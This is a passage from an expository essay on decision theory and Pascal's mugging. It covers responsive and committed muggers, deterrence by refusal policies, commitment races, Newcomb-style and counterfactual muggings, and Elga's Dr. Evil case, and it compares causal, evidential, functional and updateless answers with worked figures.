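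To set this up, Omega had to know the threshold well enough to choose odds between one and two in a million. The victim can defend himself by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first, or by deciding before the toss which ticket he wants and sticking to it. The latter defence requires him to turn down a trade that his own rule recommends once the coin has landed.

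## When the mugger approaches only those he expects to pay

In the cases so far, the mugger always makes his demand, and the victim only has to decide how to answer. A responsive mugger first predicts the answer and leaves alone anyone he expects to refuse. How a person would respond to a threat therefore helps determine whether she receives one.

### The order of events

In an example with ordinary stakes, a man is thinking of threatening to break a shopkeeper's window unless she gives him $5. The window would cost $100 to replace.

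1. The shopkeeper has a policy, which is either to pay people who make such threats or to refuse them.
2. The man predicts what she would do.
3. He decides whether to make the demand.
4. If he makes it, she pays or refuses.
5. If she refuses, he breaks the window or leaves it alone.

Suppose that making the demand costs him $1 in time and risk, and breaking the window would cost him another $20 because the police might catch him. If he expects her to pay, he expects to make $4. If he expects her to refuse, he expects to lose $1, or $21 if he carries out the threat, so he walks on. Her policy of refusing has protected her at step 3, before either of them has spoken. This works only if he reads her policy correctly and wants the money, since a man who simply enjoys breaking windows will come in anyway.

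Now suppose she doesn't think about the matter until she hears the threat. At that point she can lose either $5 or a $100 window, so she pays. The man can predict this as easily as he could have predicted a refusal, so he makes his demand, just as he would if she had a policy of paying.

### "Please Pascal-mug me!"

Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* made versions of this argument in 2007. One warned that a policy of taking such threats seriously would encourage people to make them. The commenter first thought this harm was far too small to justify ignoring 3^^^^3 deaths, but then noticed that a victim busy with false threats would be less able to respond to a real one.

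Another commenter suggested that the victim should calculate the expected utility of following a rule that leaves him vulnerable to anyone who claims vast powers. Strangers could use the rule to make him do great harm, which counts against it. But the commenter accepted that if the calculation still favoured paying, being vulnerable might be correct, however absurd it seems. Someone else agreed, because a mistake affecting 3^^^^3 people would be too serious to risk.

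Later comments are more confident. One says that a policy of paying is like posting "Please Pascal-mug me!" where many rationalists will see it. Another says that a mugger who succeeds once will keep coming back and will try everyone else who reasons the same way, so paying would eventually cost them all their money. A third compares the case to hostage-taking and argues for letting the hostages die if necessary, because giving in produces more hostage-takers.

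Most of these arguments depend on others learning of the payment. They give the victim no reason to refuse if he can pay in secret and the mugger will never return or tell anyone. A mugger who predicts his victims doesn't need to hear about earlier payments, so a policy of refusal can deter him from making even a single secret demand.

When someone pointed out that the "Please Pascal-mug me!" argument lacked a calculation, its author guessed that a person who refuses might meet five such muggers in total, that a policy of paying would increase this number by about 1,000%, and that paying a mugger would change the likelihood of a calamity by about 2%. Let x be the chance of a calamity each time the person refuses, and suppose that paying reduces it by 2%. Five refusals then carry a total risk of 5x, while 55 payments carry 55 × 0.98x, or 53.9x. On these figures, a policy of paying makes a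 calamity nearly eleven times as likely.

This assumes that the extra fifty muggers are as dangerous as the original five. If they come because they have heard about an easy five dollars, they are probably frauds who will hurt nobody. Only the original five then pose a risk, which is 5x for someone who refuses and 4.9x for someone who pays. The payer spends $275 on 55 muggers to reduce the risk by 0.1x, and when 3^^^^3 lives are at stake, that is worth the money unless x is almost unimaginably small. A reply in the thread makes the same objection, that no drawback of attracting muggers can outweigh 3^^^3 times its probability.

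### Refusing without having promised to

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theorists resist extortion and don't need to bind themselves in advance to do so. When the shopkeeper considers refusing, she assumes that the man's model of her would have refused too, so he would have stayed away. When she considers paying, she assumes he would have come. If he predicts perfectly, refusing loses her nothing and paying loses her $5, so she refuses.

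Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, leads to the same answer. It tells an agent to choose the policy that does best by the probabilities she had before she observed anything. Dai had already given similar advice in a 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*. He recommended asking which option you would prefer everyone with your perceptions and memories to choose, without asking which universe you are probably in. A shopkeeper who follows updateless decision theory still counts the cases in which the man walks past her shop when she compares the two policies, even though he is now standing in it.

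A causal theorist pays, because refusing can't undo the man's decision to come in. But, as in Newcomb's problem, she would gladly have committed herself beforehand, in this case to refusing, if she could have done so before he made his prediction. She wouldn't commit to refusing a man who threatens every shop on the street regardless, since he would still threaten her and then break her window. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same contrast with the smoking case, where she would reject a binding promise to give up smoking because it would do nothing for her health.

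An evidential theorist also pays the window-breaker, because once he has made the threat, refusing is strong evidence that the window will break. She can even lose money to someone who threatens nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a trading program that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty can predict the program's choices from its source code. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and asks for $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

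If the program follows evidential decision theory, it calculates that paying would mean no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean a scandal and a loss of $150 million. So it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. A program that pays hears from the researcher 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, counting the occasional scandal. One that refuses hears from the researcher only when there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average.

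### A threat already on the table

The obvious objection to the functional theorist is that she ignores what she can see. The man is at the counter, the window is in danger, and she is giving up $100 to save $5. He would have stayed away if he had expected her to refuse, but that hardly helps her now that he is there.

She can reply that he came because of what he predicted she would do in this situation. If she intends to refuse but would pay once threatened, a competent predictor will know that she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that she shouldn't imagine her action today differing from a sufficiently good prediction of it made yesterday. If his prediction is perfect, he never approaches a shopkeeper who would refuse, and only models the encounter to predict her response.

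Real predictors make mistakes, so some people who refuse will still receive threats and have their windows broken. Suppose 100 men consider threatening the shopkeeper over the years, and any who do threaten her will break her windows if she refuses.

| Accuracy of the predictions | Threats if she pays | Total payments | Threats if she refuses | Cost of broken windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | $450 | 10 | $1,000 |
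| 95% | 95 | $475 | 5 | $500 |
| 99% | 99 | $495 | 1 | $100 |
| 100% | 100 | $500 | 0 | $0 |

With 99% accuracy, a policy of refusal saves her $395. But on the one day when a man misreads her, refusing costs her $95 more than paying would. A causal theorist, who evaluates the single act, can accept both figures and still say that she ought to pay that day. A functional theorist, who evaluates the policy, answers that she can't have the savings unless she is someone who would refuse that day too.

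The arithmetic does show how accurate the predictor has to be. If a is his accuracy, a policy of refusal is cheaper when

a × c > (1 − a) × N,

where c is the payment and N the harm. For a $100 window and a $5 demand, he has to be right more than about 95.2% of the time. If he threatens $1 million of damage, he can be wrong no more than about once in 200,000 predictions. If he threatens 3^^^^3 lives, his error rate has to be smaller than anyone could ever verify.

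If the victim thinks that only a fraction s of such muggers would carry out the threat, the error rate has to be below about c/(s × N), which still shrinks towards zero as N grows for a fixed s. So even someone who accepts the whole functional argument can't rely on it against Pascal's mugger unless she is practically certain that he never makes a mistake.

### A thousand frauds and one genuine mugger

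Deterrence also fails against a genuine mugger who threatens people regardless of what he predicts. Suppose instead that over the shopkeeper's lifetime 1,000 frauds consider demanding $5 from her and threatening to kill N people if she refuses. They predict her answer with 99% accuracy, and none of them would or could kill anybody. If her policy is to pay, 990 of them approach her and she loses $4,950. If her policy is to refuse, ten approach her by mistake and she loses nothing.

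Suppose there is also a small chance that, once in her life, a genuine mugger makes the same threat regardless of what he expects her to do. She can't tell him from the frauds, so N people live if she pays everyone and die if she refuses everyone. Suppose she values a life at $1 million and the chance of meeting him is one in a billion when N is 1,000. Her expected loss from refusing depends on how that chance changes as N grows.

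| N | Chance stays the same | Chance falls as 1/√N | Chance falls as 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| 1 million | $1,000 | about $32 | $1 |
| 1 billion | $1 million | $1,000 | $1 |
| 1 trillion | $1 billion | about $32,000 | $1 |

She should refuse as long as the figure is below the $4,950 that paying would cost her. If the chance stays the same as N grows, she should switch to paying when N reaches about 5 million. If it falls as 1/√N, she should switch at about 25 billion. She can keep refusing for every N only if the chance falls about as fast as 1/N. The muggers' foresight gives her no reason to expect such a fall, because this man doesn't act on his predictions. She would need another reason, such as the leverage penalty, and would have to accept the problems that come with it.

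More frauds would make paying more expensive, but she can't lose more than she owns. Like HopeFox's victim, she might run out of money before the genuine mugger arrives. If she can spare $990, she can pay 198 times. If the genuine mugger is equally likely to turn up at any point among the 990 frauds, she has about a one-in-five chance of still being able to pay him. That divides the expected benefit of paying by about five, which the mugger can offset by naming a larger number.

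She could also pay at random. A fraud who spends $1 on each attempt to get $5 needs more than a 20% chance of success. If she rolls a die after every threat and pays only on a six, he expects about 83 cents per attempt, so he stays away unless he can predict the roll. She would still pay the genuine mugger one time in six. This policy costs her little and removes a sixth of the expected loss from refusing, but for a large enough N the remaining five-sixths is still more than $4,950.

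Another commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* proposes judging a policy by its median result over a whole lifetime. Suppose a person gives each mugger's story a 5% chance of being true. If she expects to hear only one, she will probably get nothing for her money, so she should refuse. If she expects to hear fifty independent stories, the probability that at least one is true is about 92%, so paying should be worth it. Under this rule, the shopkeeper should refuse for every N, but only because the median is unaffected by the genuine mugger, whom she will almost certainly never meet.

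Functional and updateless theorists who maximise expected utility therefore need not refuse every threat. They compare policies, and paying is the better policy if the chance of a genuine mugger who ignores his predictions falls too slowly as the stakes grow.

### Driving away a benefactor

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, while Bostrom's makes a promise. The rule of paying when p(N) × N exceeds c is the same for both, but the difference matters when the mugger is responsive. Suppose he predicts perfectly and always keeps his word.

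| | Victim whose policy is to pay | Victim whose policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Mugger threatens a harm of N | Loses c | Loses nothing |
| Mugger promises a benefit of N | Gains N − c | Gains nothing |

The mugger stays away from a victim who has a policy of refusing. This policy saves the victim c if the mugger makes threats, but forfeits N − c if he makes promises. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is a responsive benefactor of this second kind, since she rescues only travellers she expects to pay her.

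Whether the mugger makes threats or promises, frauds can exploit a policy of paying, and refusing a genuine mugger who ignores his predictions carries an expected loss. But if a genuine mugger acts on perfect predictions, a policy of refusing does harm only when he makes promises. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that such a mugger exists and takes an interest in the shopkeeper. If he would threaten a billion lives, her policy of refusing does no harm, because he never makes the threat. If he would save a billion people who are otherwise going to die, her policy loses one life on average, which she values at $1 million. Bostrom's version, in which the mugger makes promises, is therefore harder to escape by refusing, and a victim who refuses every stranger with a large number because refusal deters extortion is wrong to extend that reasoning to promises.

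### Is it a threat or an offer?

A useful test of whether the mugger is making a threat or an offer is what he would have done if he had expected a refusal. He is making a threat if he would have left everyone alone, and an offer if the harm would have happened anyway and the payment prevents it. His wording doesn't settle the question, because a pharmacist can truthfully say that a patient will die unless someone pays for the medicine without threatening anyone. The patient would have been just as ill if she had never opened the shop.

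One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* thinks the original threat is weaker than it sounds, because the mugger has to create the people before he can kill them, and their lives may be good enough to make up for their deaths. In the commenter's stronger version, the people are already living worthwhile lives in a simulation, and the mugger will end it unless he gets $5. This could be a threat or an offer. If he would leave the simulation running whenever he expected a refusal, he is extorting money, and a policy of refusal protects the people inside. If he would otherwise switch it off because he can't pay for the electricity, he is raising money to save them, and they die if people refuse to pay.

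The victim usually can't observe what the mugger would have done, but he can ask whether the mugger would have any reason to cause the harm if it couldn't influence anyone. Someone who breaks a shopkeeper's window gains only by frightening the next shopkeeper, while the owner of an expensive simulation saves money by ending it. But a mugger who can read his victim knows which motive the victim will find persuasive. If the victim refuses threats and accepts offers, every extortionist will claim that he needs the money for electricity to keep a simulation running.

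With stakes this large, that claim can affect the victim's decision even if he thinks it unlikely. Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a man who talks about N deaths is honestly trying to prevent them, and would have gone elsewhere if he had expected a refusal. Refusing then means an expected loss of N/1,000,000 lives, while refusing an extortionist saves the victim at most $5 per demand. To keep a policy of refusal, he needs the chance of a genuine offer to fall about as fast as 1/N too as N grows.

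### Who commits first

A policy of refusal works on the window-breaker because he adjusts his plans to the shopkeeper's. He might do better if he can commit to threatening her whether or not he expects her to pay, and to breaking the window if she refuses.

| | He threatens her only if he expects payment | He always threatens her and follows through |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | She loses $5 and he gains $4 | She loses $5 and he gains $4 |
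| She refuses | Neither loses anything | She loses $100 and he loses $21 |

He does best to leave her alone if he knows she will refuse no matter what, and she does best to pay if she knows he will follow through no matter what. So each wants to commit first and make sure the other finds out. If both commit without checking, they end up in the bottom right corner, the worst result for both.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applies this worry to consequentialists, meaning agents who choose entirely by expected consequences. They don't care how their options came about, even if someone arranged them out of malice. He argues that such agents can want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. An agent who commits early knows less about the other side, but if the agent waits to learn more, the other side may commit first.

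The man's commitment is profitable because the shopkeeper ignores why he made it. She pays because her window will break if she doesn't, even though he bound himself only to get her money. She could instead adopt a policy of refusing anyone who commits himself for that reason. A man who learned of this policy before committing himself would have nothing to gain by doing so, but one who learned of it too late would still break her window.

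A policy of paying only those muggers who would have come anyway gives every responsive mugger a reason to become one of them. This undermines the policy's apparent appeal as a compromise, which is that it turns away the responsive frauds but still pays the one genuine mugger whom refusal can't deter.

For a mugger who makes threats, the ability to predict his victim can therefore be a handicap. If he looks at her policy before settling his own and sees that she will refuse, he has a reason to give up, but if he commits without looking, her policy can't influence him. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally relied on the idea that an agent can easily resist the influence of another agent's predicted choices by not simulating that other agent until it has made its own commitment.

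In April 2025 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and withdrew that reason, but still thought the proposal might stop a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster. For example, two people dividing $100 might commit to taking at least $55 and at least $50. Their demands exceed the total by only $5, but if neither can give way, both may end up with nothing. The window-breaker and the shopkeeper are in a harder position, because he is committed to getting her money and she is committed to giving him none.

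A mugger who has committed himself without looking makes his threat regardless of what he predicts, so Pascal's victim can't assume that a mugger with perfect foresight is responsive. The better the mugger understands the strategy, the more reason he may have to ignore what he foresees. A widespread policy of refusing even committed muggers would remove much of that reason, but only for muggers who had considered the policy before committing.

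Muggers can also compete by raising the stakes. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* announces an "anti-mugging", a promise to do something much worse to anyone who gives in than whatever the mugger threatened. If the victim believed it, he would have a reason to refuse, and any responsive mugger who knew this would stay away. Another commenter replies that "much worse" isn't nearly enough, because a general announcement is less credible than a personal threat. To compensate, the anti-mugger has to threaten a harm so much larger that writing it takes up-arrow notation. Someone else imagines an agent who enjoys interfering and has arranged to cancel out the effect of any such promise. A reader asks whether the warning also applies to the anti-mugger's own threat, and is told that it covers ordinary muggings and not "metamuggings".

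## When the mugger has acted before the victim chooses

The window-breaker used his prediction to decide whom to threaten, but the shopkeeper's window was still intact when she answered him. A mugger can also act first and ask for money afterwards, just as Omega fills box B or leaves it empty before the player chooses.

### A mugging in the form of Newcomb's problem

Suppose a mugger studied his victim yesterday and predicted whether she would pay him today. If he expected her to refuse, he caused a harm of size N somewhere she can't see. If he expected her to pay, he did nothing. He now tells her all this and asks for his money. He will do nothing more, whatever she answers. Let q be her credence that he is genuine, meaning that he had the power to cause the harm and acted as he says. If he isn't genuine, no harm has happened and none will.

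A causal decision theorist refuses to pay, because the harm has either happened already or it hasn't, and paying costs her c either way. She refuses even when the threat is 3^^^^3 deaths. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugging* could still get her money, because he acts after hearing her answer. But if the new mugger is genuine and predicts well, he foresaw her refusal and has probably done the harm. If she had known of his scheme two days ago, and thought the expected harm large enough, she would have bound herself to pay.

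An evidential decision theorist asks what each answer would tell her about yesterday. Let r be the mugger's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who pay and people who refuse. If she refuses, the probability that he did the harm is q × r. If she pays, it is q × (1 − r). She therefore pays if

(2r − 1) × q × N > c.

In Bostrom's version, Pascal has a wallet worth 1 Util and gives a credence q of 10^−16 to the mugger's promise of 10^18 Utils. If the promise becomes a harm N of the same size, q × N is 100, so 2r − 1 has to exceed 0.01. An accuracy r above 50.5% is enough, which is half a percentage point better than chance.

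As N grows, the accuracy the mugger needs falls towards 50%, so for a large enough N he only has to predict his victim slightly better than chance. With deterrence, by contrast, a larger threat required a predictor closer to perfect before refusal became the better policy.

The mugger's overall accuracy can be misleading, however. If 95% of people refuse and he always predicts refusal, he is right 95% of the time, but he does the harm in every case, so paying is no evidence that he held back. When his accuracy differs between refusers and payers, 2r − 1 is replaced by his accuracy among refusers plus his accuracy among payers, minus 1. For this mugger, that is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the evidential theorist does not pay.

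### Knowing the victim better than she knows herself

The victim has to estimate the mugger's accuracy using everything she knows, including about herself. If she has already noticed that she is about to refuse, she learns little more about his prediction by refusing. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that enough self-knowledge usually stops evidential theorists from choosing an act merely because it would be good news.

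Lê Nguyên Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, works out how much the predictor has to know. He divides the player into Emma, who forms beliefs, and Dan, who decides. Emma can't be certain what Dan will do. Omega starts from Emma's prior, has all her data and perhaps more, and calculates his own probability that Dan will take one box. He then fills the opaque box with that probability.

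Let m be Emma's probability that Dan will take one box. Let σ² be the variance of Omega's probability as she sees it, which measures how far she expects his estimate to lie from hers. Hoang proves that learning that Dan took one box would raise her probability that the box is full, compared with learning that he took both, by

σ² / (m × (1 − m)).

Emma prefers one box if and only if this is at least the sure reward divided by the large one. For rewards of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that ratio is 0.001.

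The same expression can replace 2r − 1 in the mugging if the probability that a genuine mugger spares the people he threatens equals his estimate of the probability that the victim will pay. Suppose she thinks she is 50% likely to pay, and q × N is 100 as before.

| What she thinks the mugger's estimate might be | σ² / (m × (1 − m)) | Expected benefit of paying | Should she pay 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
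| 50% | 0 | 0 | No |
| 45% or 55% | 0.01 | 1 | Makes no difference |
| 40% or 60% | 0.04 | 4 | Yes |
| 25% or 75% | 0.25 | 25 | Yes |
| 1% or 99% | about 0.96 | about 96 | Yes |

The victim's best choice depends on whether she thinks the mugger knows more about her than she does. If she thinks he has only the data she has about herself, she refuses however large N is. If she expects him to be nearly certain of her answer, whichever it is, she pays whenever q × N is well above c.

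Real muggers fit the assumptions badly, because a stranger lacks most of the victim's memories. Hoang leaves open what happens when each side has data the other lacks, though he expects the same general pattern. He also notes that a predictor can have an advantage without being supernatural. A philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students might predict the next student's choice rather well, and a con artist could learn about hesitant victims in the same way. If the stakes are 3^^^^3 lives and q doesn't shrink to match, even a slight advantage of this kind is enough.

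Hoang has another result about predictors who know a person's forecast of herself. Omega sets out ten boxes and puts a prize in the first one that Emma thinks Dan is at most 10% likely to choose. Emma can work out which box that is, but she must still think Dan is at least 90% likely to open a different one. No way of making decisions can guarantee that Emma will approve of the outcome.

### Did he model her reasoning?

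A functional decision theorist pays if the stakes are high enough and the mugger made his prediction by modelling how she decides. If her decision procedure leads her to pay today, an accurate model of it predicted yesterday that she would, so the mugger did no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link between her choice and his model *subjunctive dependence*.

The victim refuses if the mugger only tested her for a gene that makes people more willing to pay, because the gene, like the lesion in the smoking case, doesn't depend on what her decision procedure concludes. An evidential decision theorist in her place may still pay if she hasn't heard the test result.

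She may not know how the mugger made his prediction. Let f be her probability that the mugger, if genuine, used a faithful model of her reasoning, and assume that otherwise his prediction doesn't depend on her reasoning. She then pays if f × q × N exceeds c. With q × N at 100, f has to be above 1%. If the mugger names a larger N, a smaller f is enough, so she may hand over her money even if she thinks he is very unlikely to be genuine and, if genuine, very unlikely to have modelled her reasoning.

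This assumes that the scheme would exist no matter what people like her did. If the mugger set it up only because he expected enough people to pay, a policy of refusing might have stopped him, as it stopped the window-breaker. If he would have punished refusers anyway, only a policy of paying prevents the harm.

### "I have predicted that you will pay"

So far the victim hasn't known what the mugger predicted. Suppose Omega, who is never wrong and never lies, tells her he has predicted that she will hand him five dollars. He makes no offer or threat. Our assumptions about Omega imply that she will pay, so his announcement seems to leave her no choice.

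But Omega can only announce a prediction that will still be true after the victim hears it, so what he can say depends on how she would react.

| Her character | If told she will pay | If told she will refuse | What Omega can announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | Pays | Pays | That she will pay |
| Always refuses | Refuses | Refuses | That she will refuse |
| Goes along with what she hears | Pays | Refuses | Either |
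| Does the opposite | Refuses | Pays | Neither |

An infallible Omega would never tell someone that she will pay if hearing this would make her refuse. If a stranger tells her the same thing and she keeps her money, she has shown that he isn't infallible. The announcement therefore gives her no reason to pay. Someone who hands over five dollars because the matter seems settled can lose the money to anyone who makes the same claim. She would also have refused if told that she would refuse, so Omega could just as truthfully have told her that.

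Omega can still predict someone who does the opposite of whatever prediction they see, as long as he keeps the prediction in a sealed envelope. Death also hides his prediction in a story that Yudkowsky and Soares retell. He meets a man in Damascus and says he is coming for him tomorrow, but doesn't say where. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death expected to find him. If the man had seen "Aleppo" in Death's appointment book, he could have stayed in Damascus.

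In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. Death perfectly predicts where the victim will go and waits for her there, so a functional theorist stays and saves the $1,000. A causal theorist can't settle on a choice, because once she expects to stay, she thinks Death will be in Damascus and wants to leave, and once she expects to leave, she wants to stay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave her a 50% chance of escaping, because she chooses as if she already had at least that chance. A mugger could copy Death by predicting whether his victim will pay and killing his hostages if he is right. If he predicts perfectly, the hostages die whether or not she pays, so she should keep her five dollars.

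A mugger who has already acted can also let the victim see the result. Suppose he kills his hostages if he predicts that she would refuse to pay after seeing them alive. He opens a door, shows her that they are alive and asks for the money. An evidential theorist who might have paid with the door closed now refuses, because she can see that the hostages are safe. A good predictor would have foreseen her refusal, so victims who reason as she does will usually find the hostages dead.

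This case is the mugging's equivalent of Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, in which the player can see into both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold in that problem, and they count it against her theory that she can expect information to harm her. A functional theorist pays the mugger for the same reason that she pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. A causal theorist would object that she is spending money to save people who are already safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people who refuse to pay on those grounds rarely find the hostages alive, because the mugger predicts their refusal.

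### The counterfactual mugging

A victim who pays after seeing the hostages at least knows that the mugger spared them. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a victim who pays knows that she has already lost a coin toss. Omega, who is completely honest, tells her that he tossed a fair coin and is asking her for $100 because it landed tails. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet him again, and even if there are parallel worlds, the coin landed tails in practically all of them.

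Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If she had known about the game beforehand, she could have signed a contract with someone else that would cost her $1,000 if she kept the $100. But she first hears of the game after the coin has landed, and Nesov asks whether giving up the money can then count as winning.

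Causal and evidential theorists refuse to pay, since paying neither causes anything good nor is evidence of it. An updateless agent pays. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes two changes an agent must make to act as she would ideally have committed to act. She must choose a rule instead of a single act, and she must stop conditioning on what she has observed. In the Newcomb form of the mugging, she has observed nothing about the prediction, so the second change makes no difference. In Nesov's case, she has seen the coin land tails, and conditioning on that removes her only reason to pay.

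One commenter under Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega apologises and says he would have given her $10,000, but his simulation of her refused to pay on tails. She would then wish she had been the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, she argues, she should want to be that sort of person, and that means paying when the coin lands tails. Another commenter objects that the coin has already landed, so heads and tails are no longer equally likely, and handing over $100 now can't improve her chance of getting $10,000.

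Arguments for paying often use more familiar examples. In one comment, a company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he wants his $100 back. One reader thinks you owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have a friendship to protect and may want Bob to do the same again, and neither reason applies to Omega. It is also unclear whether Bob would have given you a winning ticket only if he expected you to pay for a losing one.

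A card game in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a better parallel. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it or keep it hidden. Suppose Bob knows her policy and states his probability that the card is high, and Alice then loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she hides every card, Bob stays at 50% and she loses 25 cents a game. If she always shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she has one, or 50 cents a game on average. The better policy therefore requires her to hide a low card and lose 25 cents, even though showing that card would cost her nothing.

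Alice presumably sees the sense in this because she expects to play again, or at least knew the rules before she drew. Nesov's victim does not expect to play again and learns the rules only after the coin toss. Demski and Garrabrant say that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, and few people have decided in advance how to respond to an honest superintelligence that makes offers based on a coin toss.

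### Paying for a lottery that is already lost

The counterfactual mugging becomes Pascalian if the prize grows and the chance of winning it shrinks. Suppose Omega held an honest draw with a 10^−16 chance of success, and the victim lost. If she had won, Omega would have given her 10^18 Utils, provided he had predicted that she would pay 1 Util after a loss. Before the draw, a policy of paying was worth about 99 Utils, which is 100 in expected winnings minus 1 in payments. An updateless agent who maximises expected utility therefore pays, although she knows that the prize is gone, whereas Pascal thought he still had a small chance of receiving his.

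In general, if w is the chance of winning, she pays when w × N is greater than (1 − w) × c. Omega can make w as small as he likes and still get her to pay by raising N. On average, he would collect from about 10^16 people like her for each one he rewarded.

A mugger in an alley could try the same story without Omega's reputation. He tells his victim that he held a draw last night, that she would have received 3^^^^3 happy days had she won, and that he would now like five dollars. He promises nothing in return, so he can't be caught breaking his word. Most victims can refuse without estimating his honesty, because he admits that paying will achieve nothing. In the terms of the original mugging, p(N) is zero. But an updateless victim has to consider how probable it was, before she met anyone, that such a being would exist, would hold such a draw and would reward only those who pay when they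 lose. If that probability is positive and doesn't fall in proportion to the prize, she ought to pay.

Other possible beings might reward the opposite policy. One commenter invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the victim may meet either being, paying Omega is the better policy in the $100 version as long as No-mega accounts for less than about 33% of their combined probability. (One commenter calculated 9/29, or 31%, by counting the $100 as $1,000.) Another objects that No-mega is no longer a serious possibility once the victim has met Omega. This objection helps only a victim who updates on that meeting. An updateless victim must still compare the two beings' prior probabilities, and at Pascalian stakes even the slightest difference between them determines what she does.

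Omega can also ask for more than money. In one comment, he would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way, and he now asks the victim to commit fifteen murders. In another, the other toss would have led him to turn ten regions the size of our observable universe into the future humanity would want, and he now asks her to blow up ours. One reader answers that a person who seems to face such a choice is more likely to have gone insane. Others call this a dodge, and one asks what she would do in a world where Omega was well known and had always kept such promises.

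The victim could instead question which prior she should use to judge her policy. If the prior includes the fact that she lost the draw, the prize has no weight and she keeps her money, but if it dates from before the draw, she pays. Someone who first adopts an updateless policy after losing can consistently commit to paying in future lotteries and still refuse to pay in this one. But the argument that she should act as the sort of person she would have wanted to be gives her no obvious reason to use a prior from after the draw rather than before it.

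### Dr. Evil's duplicate

If Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation, the person facing him might be the simulation. In the Newcomb form of the mugging, a victim who thinks she may be the simulation the mugger ran yesterday has a causal reason to pay, even if she is a causal theorist, because the simulation's answer determines whether he does the harm. If she assigns a probability of one half to being the simulation, given that the mugger is genuine, and q × N is again 100, paying has an expected benefit of 50.

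Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a threat that works only because the victim can't tell which person he is. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

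Elga supports the figure of 50% with the case of Al, whom researchers duplicate while he sleeps. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, but the result doesn't affect the duplication. When Al wakes, he should still give heads a probability of 10%, and learning that he is Al rather than the duplicate shouldn't change this.

Now suppose only Al wakes on heads, and only the duplicate wakes on tails. Elga says whoever wakes should still give heads 10%, because somebody was going to wake with these experiences anyway. In the original version, then, if Al learns that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, he should also leave heads at 10%. For both pieces of information to leave heads at 10%, "Al after tails" and "the duplicate after tails" must be equally probable, which makes each 45%. The two possibilities after heads get 5% each, so Al should be 50% confident that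 he is Al.

Suppose Dr. Evil would lose 1 unit of utility by surrendering and 100 by being tortured. Before the message, he might have put the chance of the Force torturing him at 10^−16, for an expected loss of 10^−14. With one duplicate, the chance is one half and the expected loss is 50. With 999 duplicates, the expected loss is 99.9. The Force raised the probability without getting any closer to his base, because it knows him well enough to copy him.

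A mugger can't get the same result merely by claiming to have made copies. Elga's principle applies only to people with indistinguishable experiences in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to extend the principle to different worlds, since we would then have to give equal credence to being ordinary people and to being brains in vats. If a victim assigns a probability of 10^−16 to a stranger's claim that he has copied her a billion times, her probability of being a copy is no higher than that. Dr. Evil is vulnerable because he knows that the Force tells the truth. A mugger without that reputation would have to prove that he can copy people, though that would be far easier than proving he can kill 3^^^^3 of them. He could then threaten an ordinary harm with an ordinary probability, and the victim would no longer face a Pascalian gamble.

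In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Brian Weatherson doubts that Dr. Evil's ignorance justifies a precise probability. A roulette player has good reason to give each number the same chance, but someone who doesn't know who he is may have no such basis. Weatherson would let him treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. With the numbers above, that range doesn't help Dr. Evil, since even a probability of 0.2 makes the expected loss 20. Weatherson also allows a range as wide as 0 to 1, and then expected utility doesn't settle what Dr. Evil should do.

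Weatherson attacks the argument about Al with a story about a horse race. Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. She is confident that each number had a one-in-six chance until she hears that Mack has won. She then knows that the die picked the winning horse, so she should be as unsure about the number rolled as she is about the race. Similarly, when only one person wakes, the coin landed heads if and only if that person is Al. Weatherson thinks Al's uncertainty about who he is should therefore make him unsure about the coin too, whereas Elga's argument needs the probability of heads to stay at exactly 10%.

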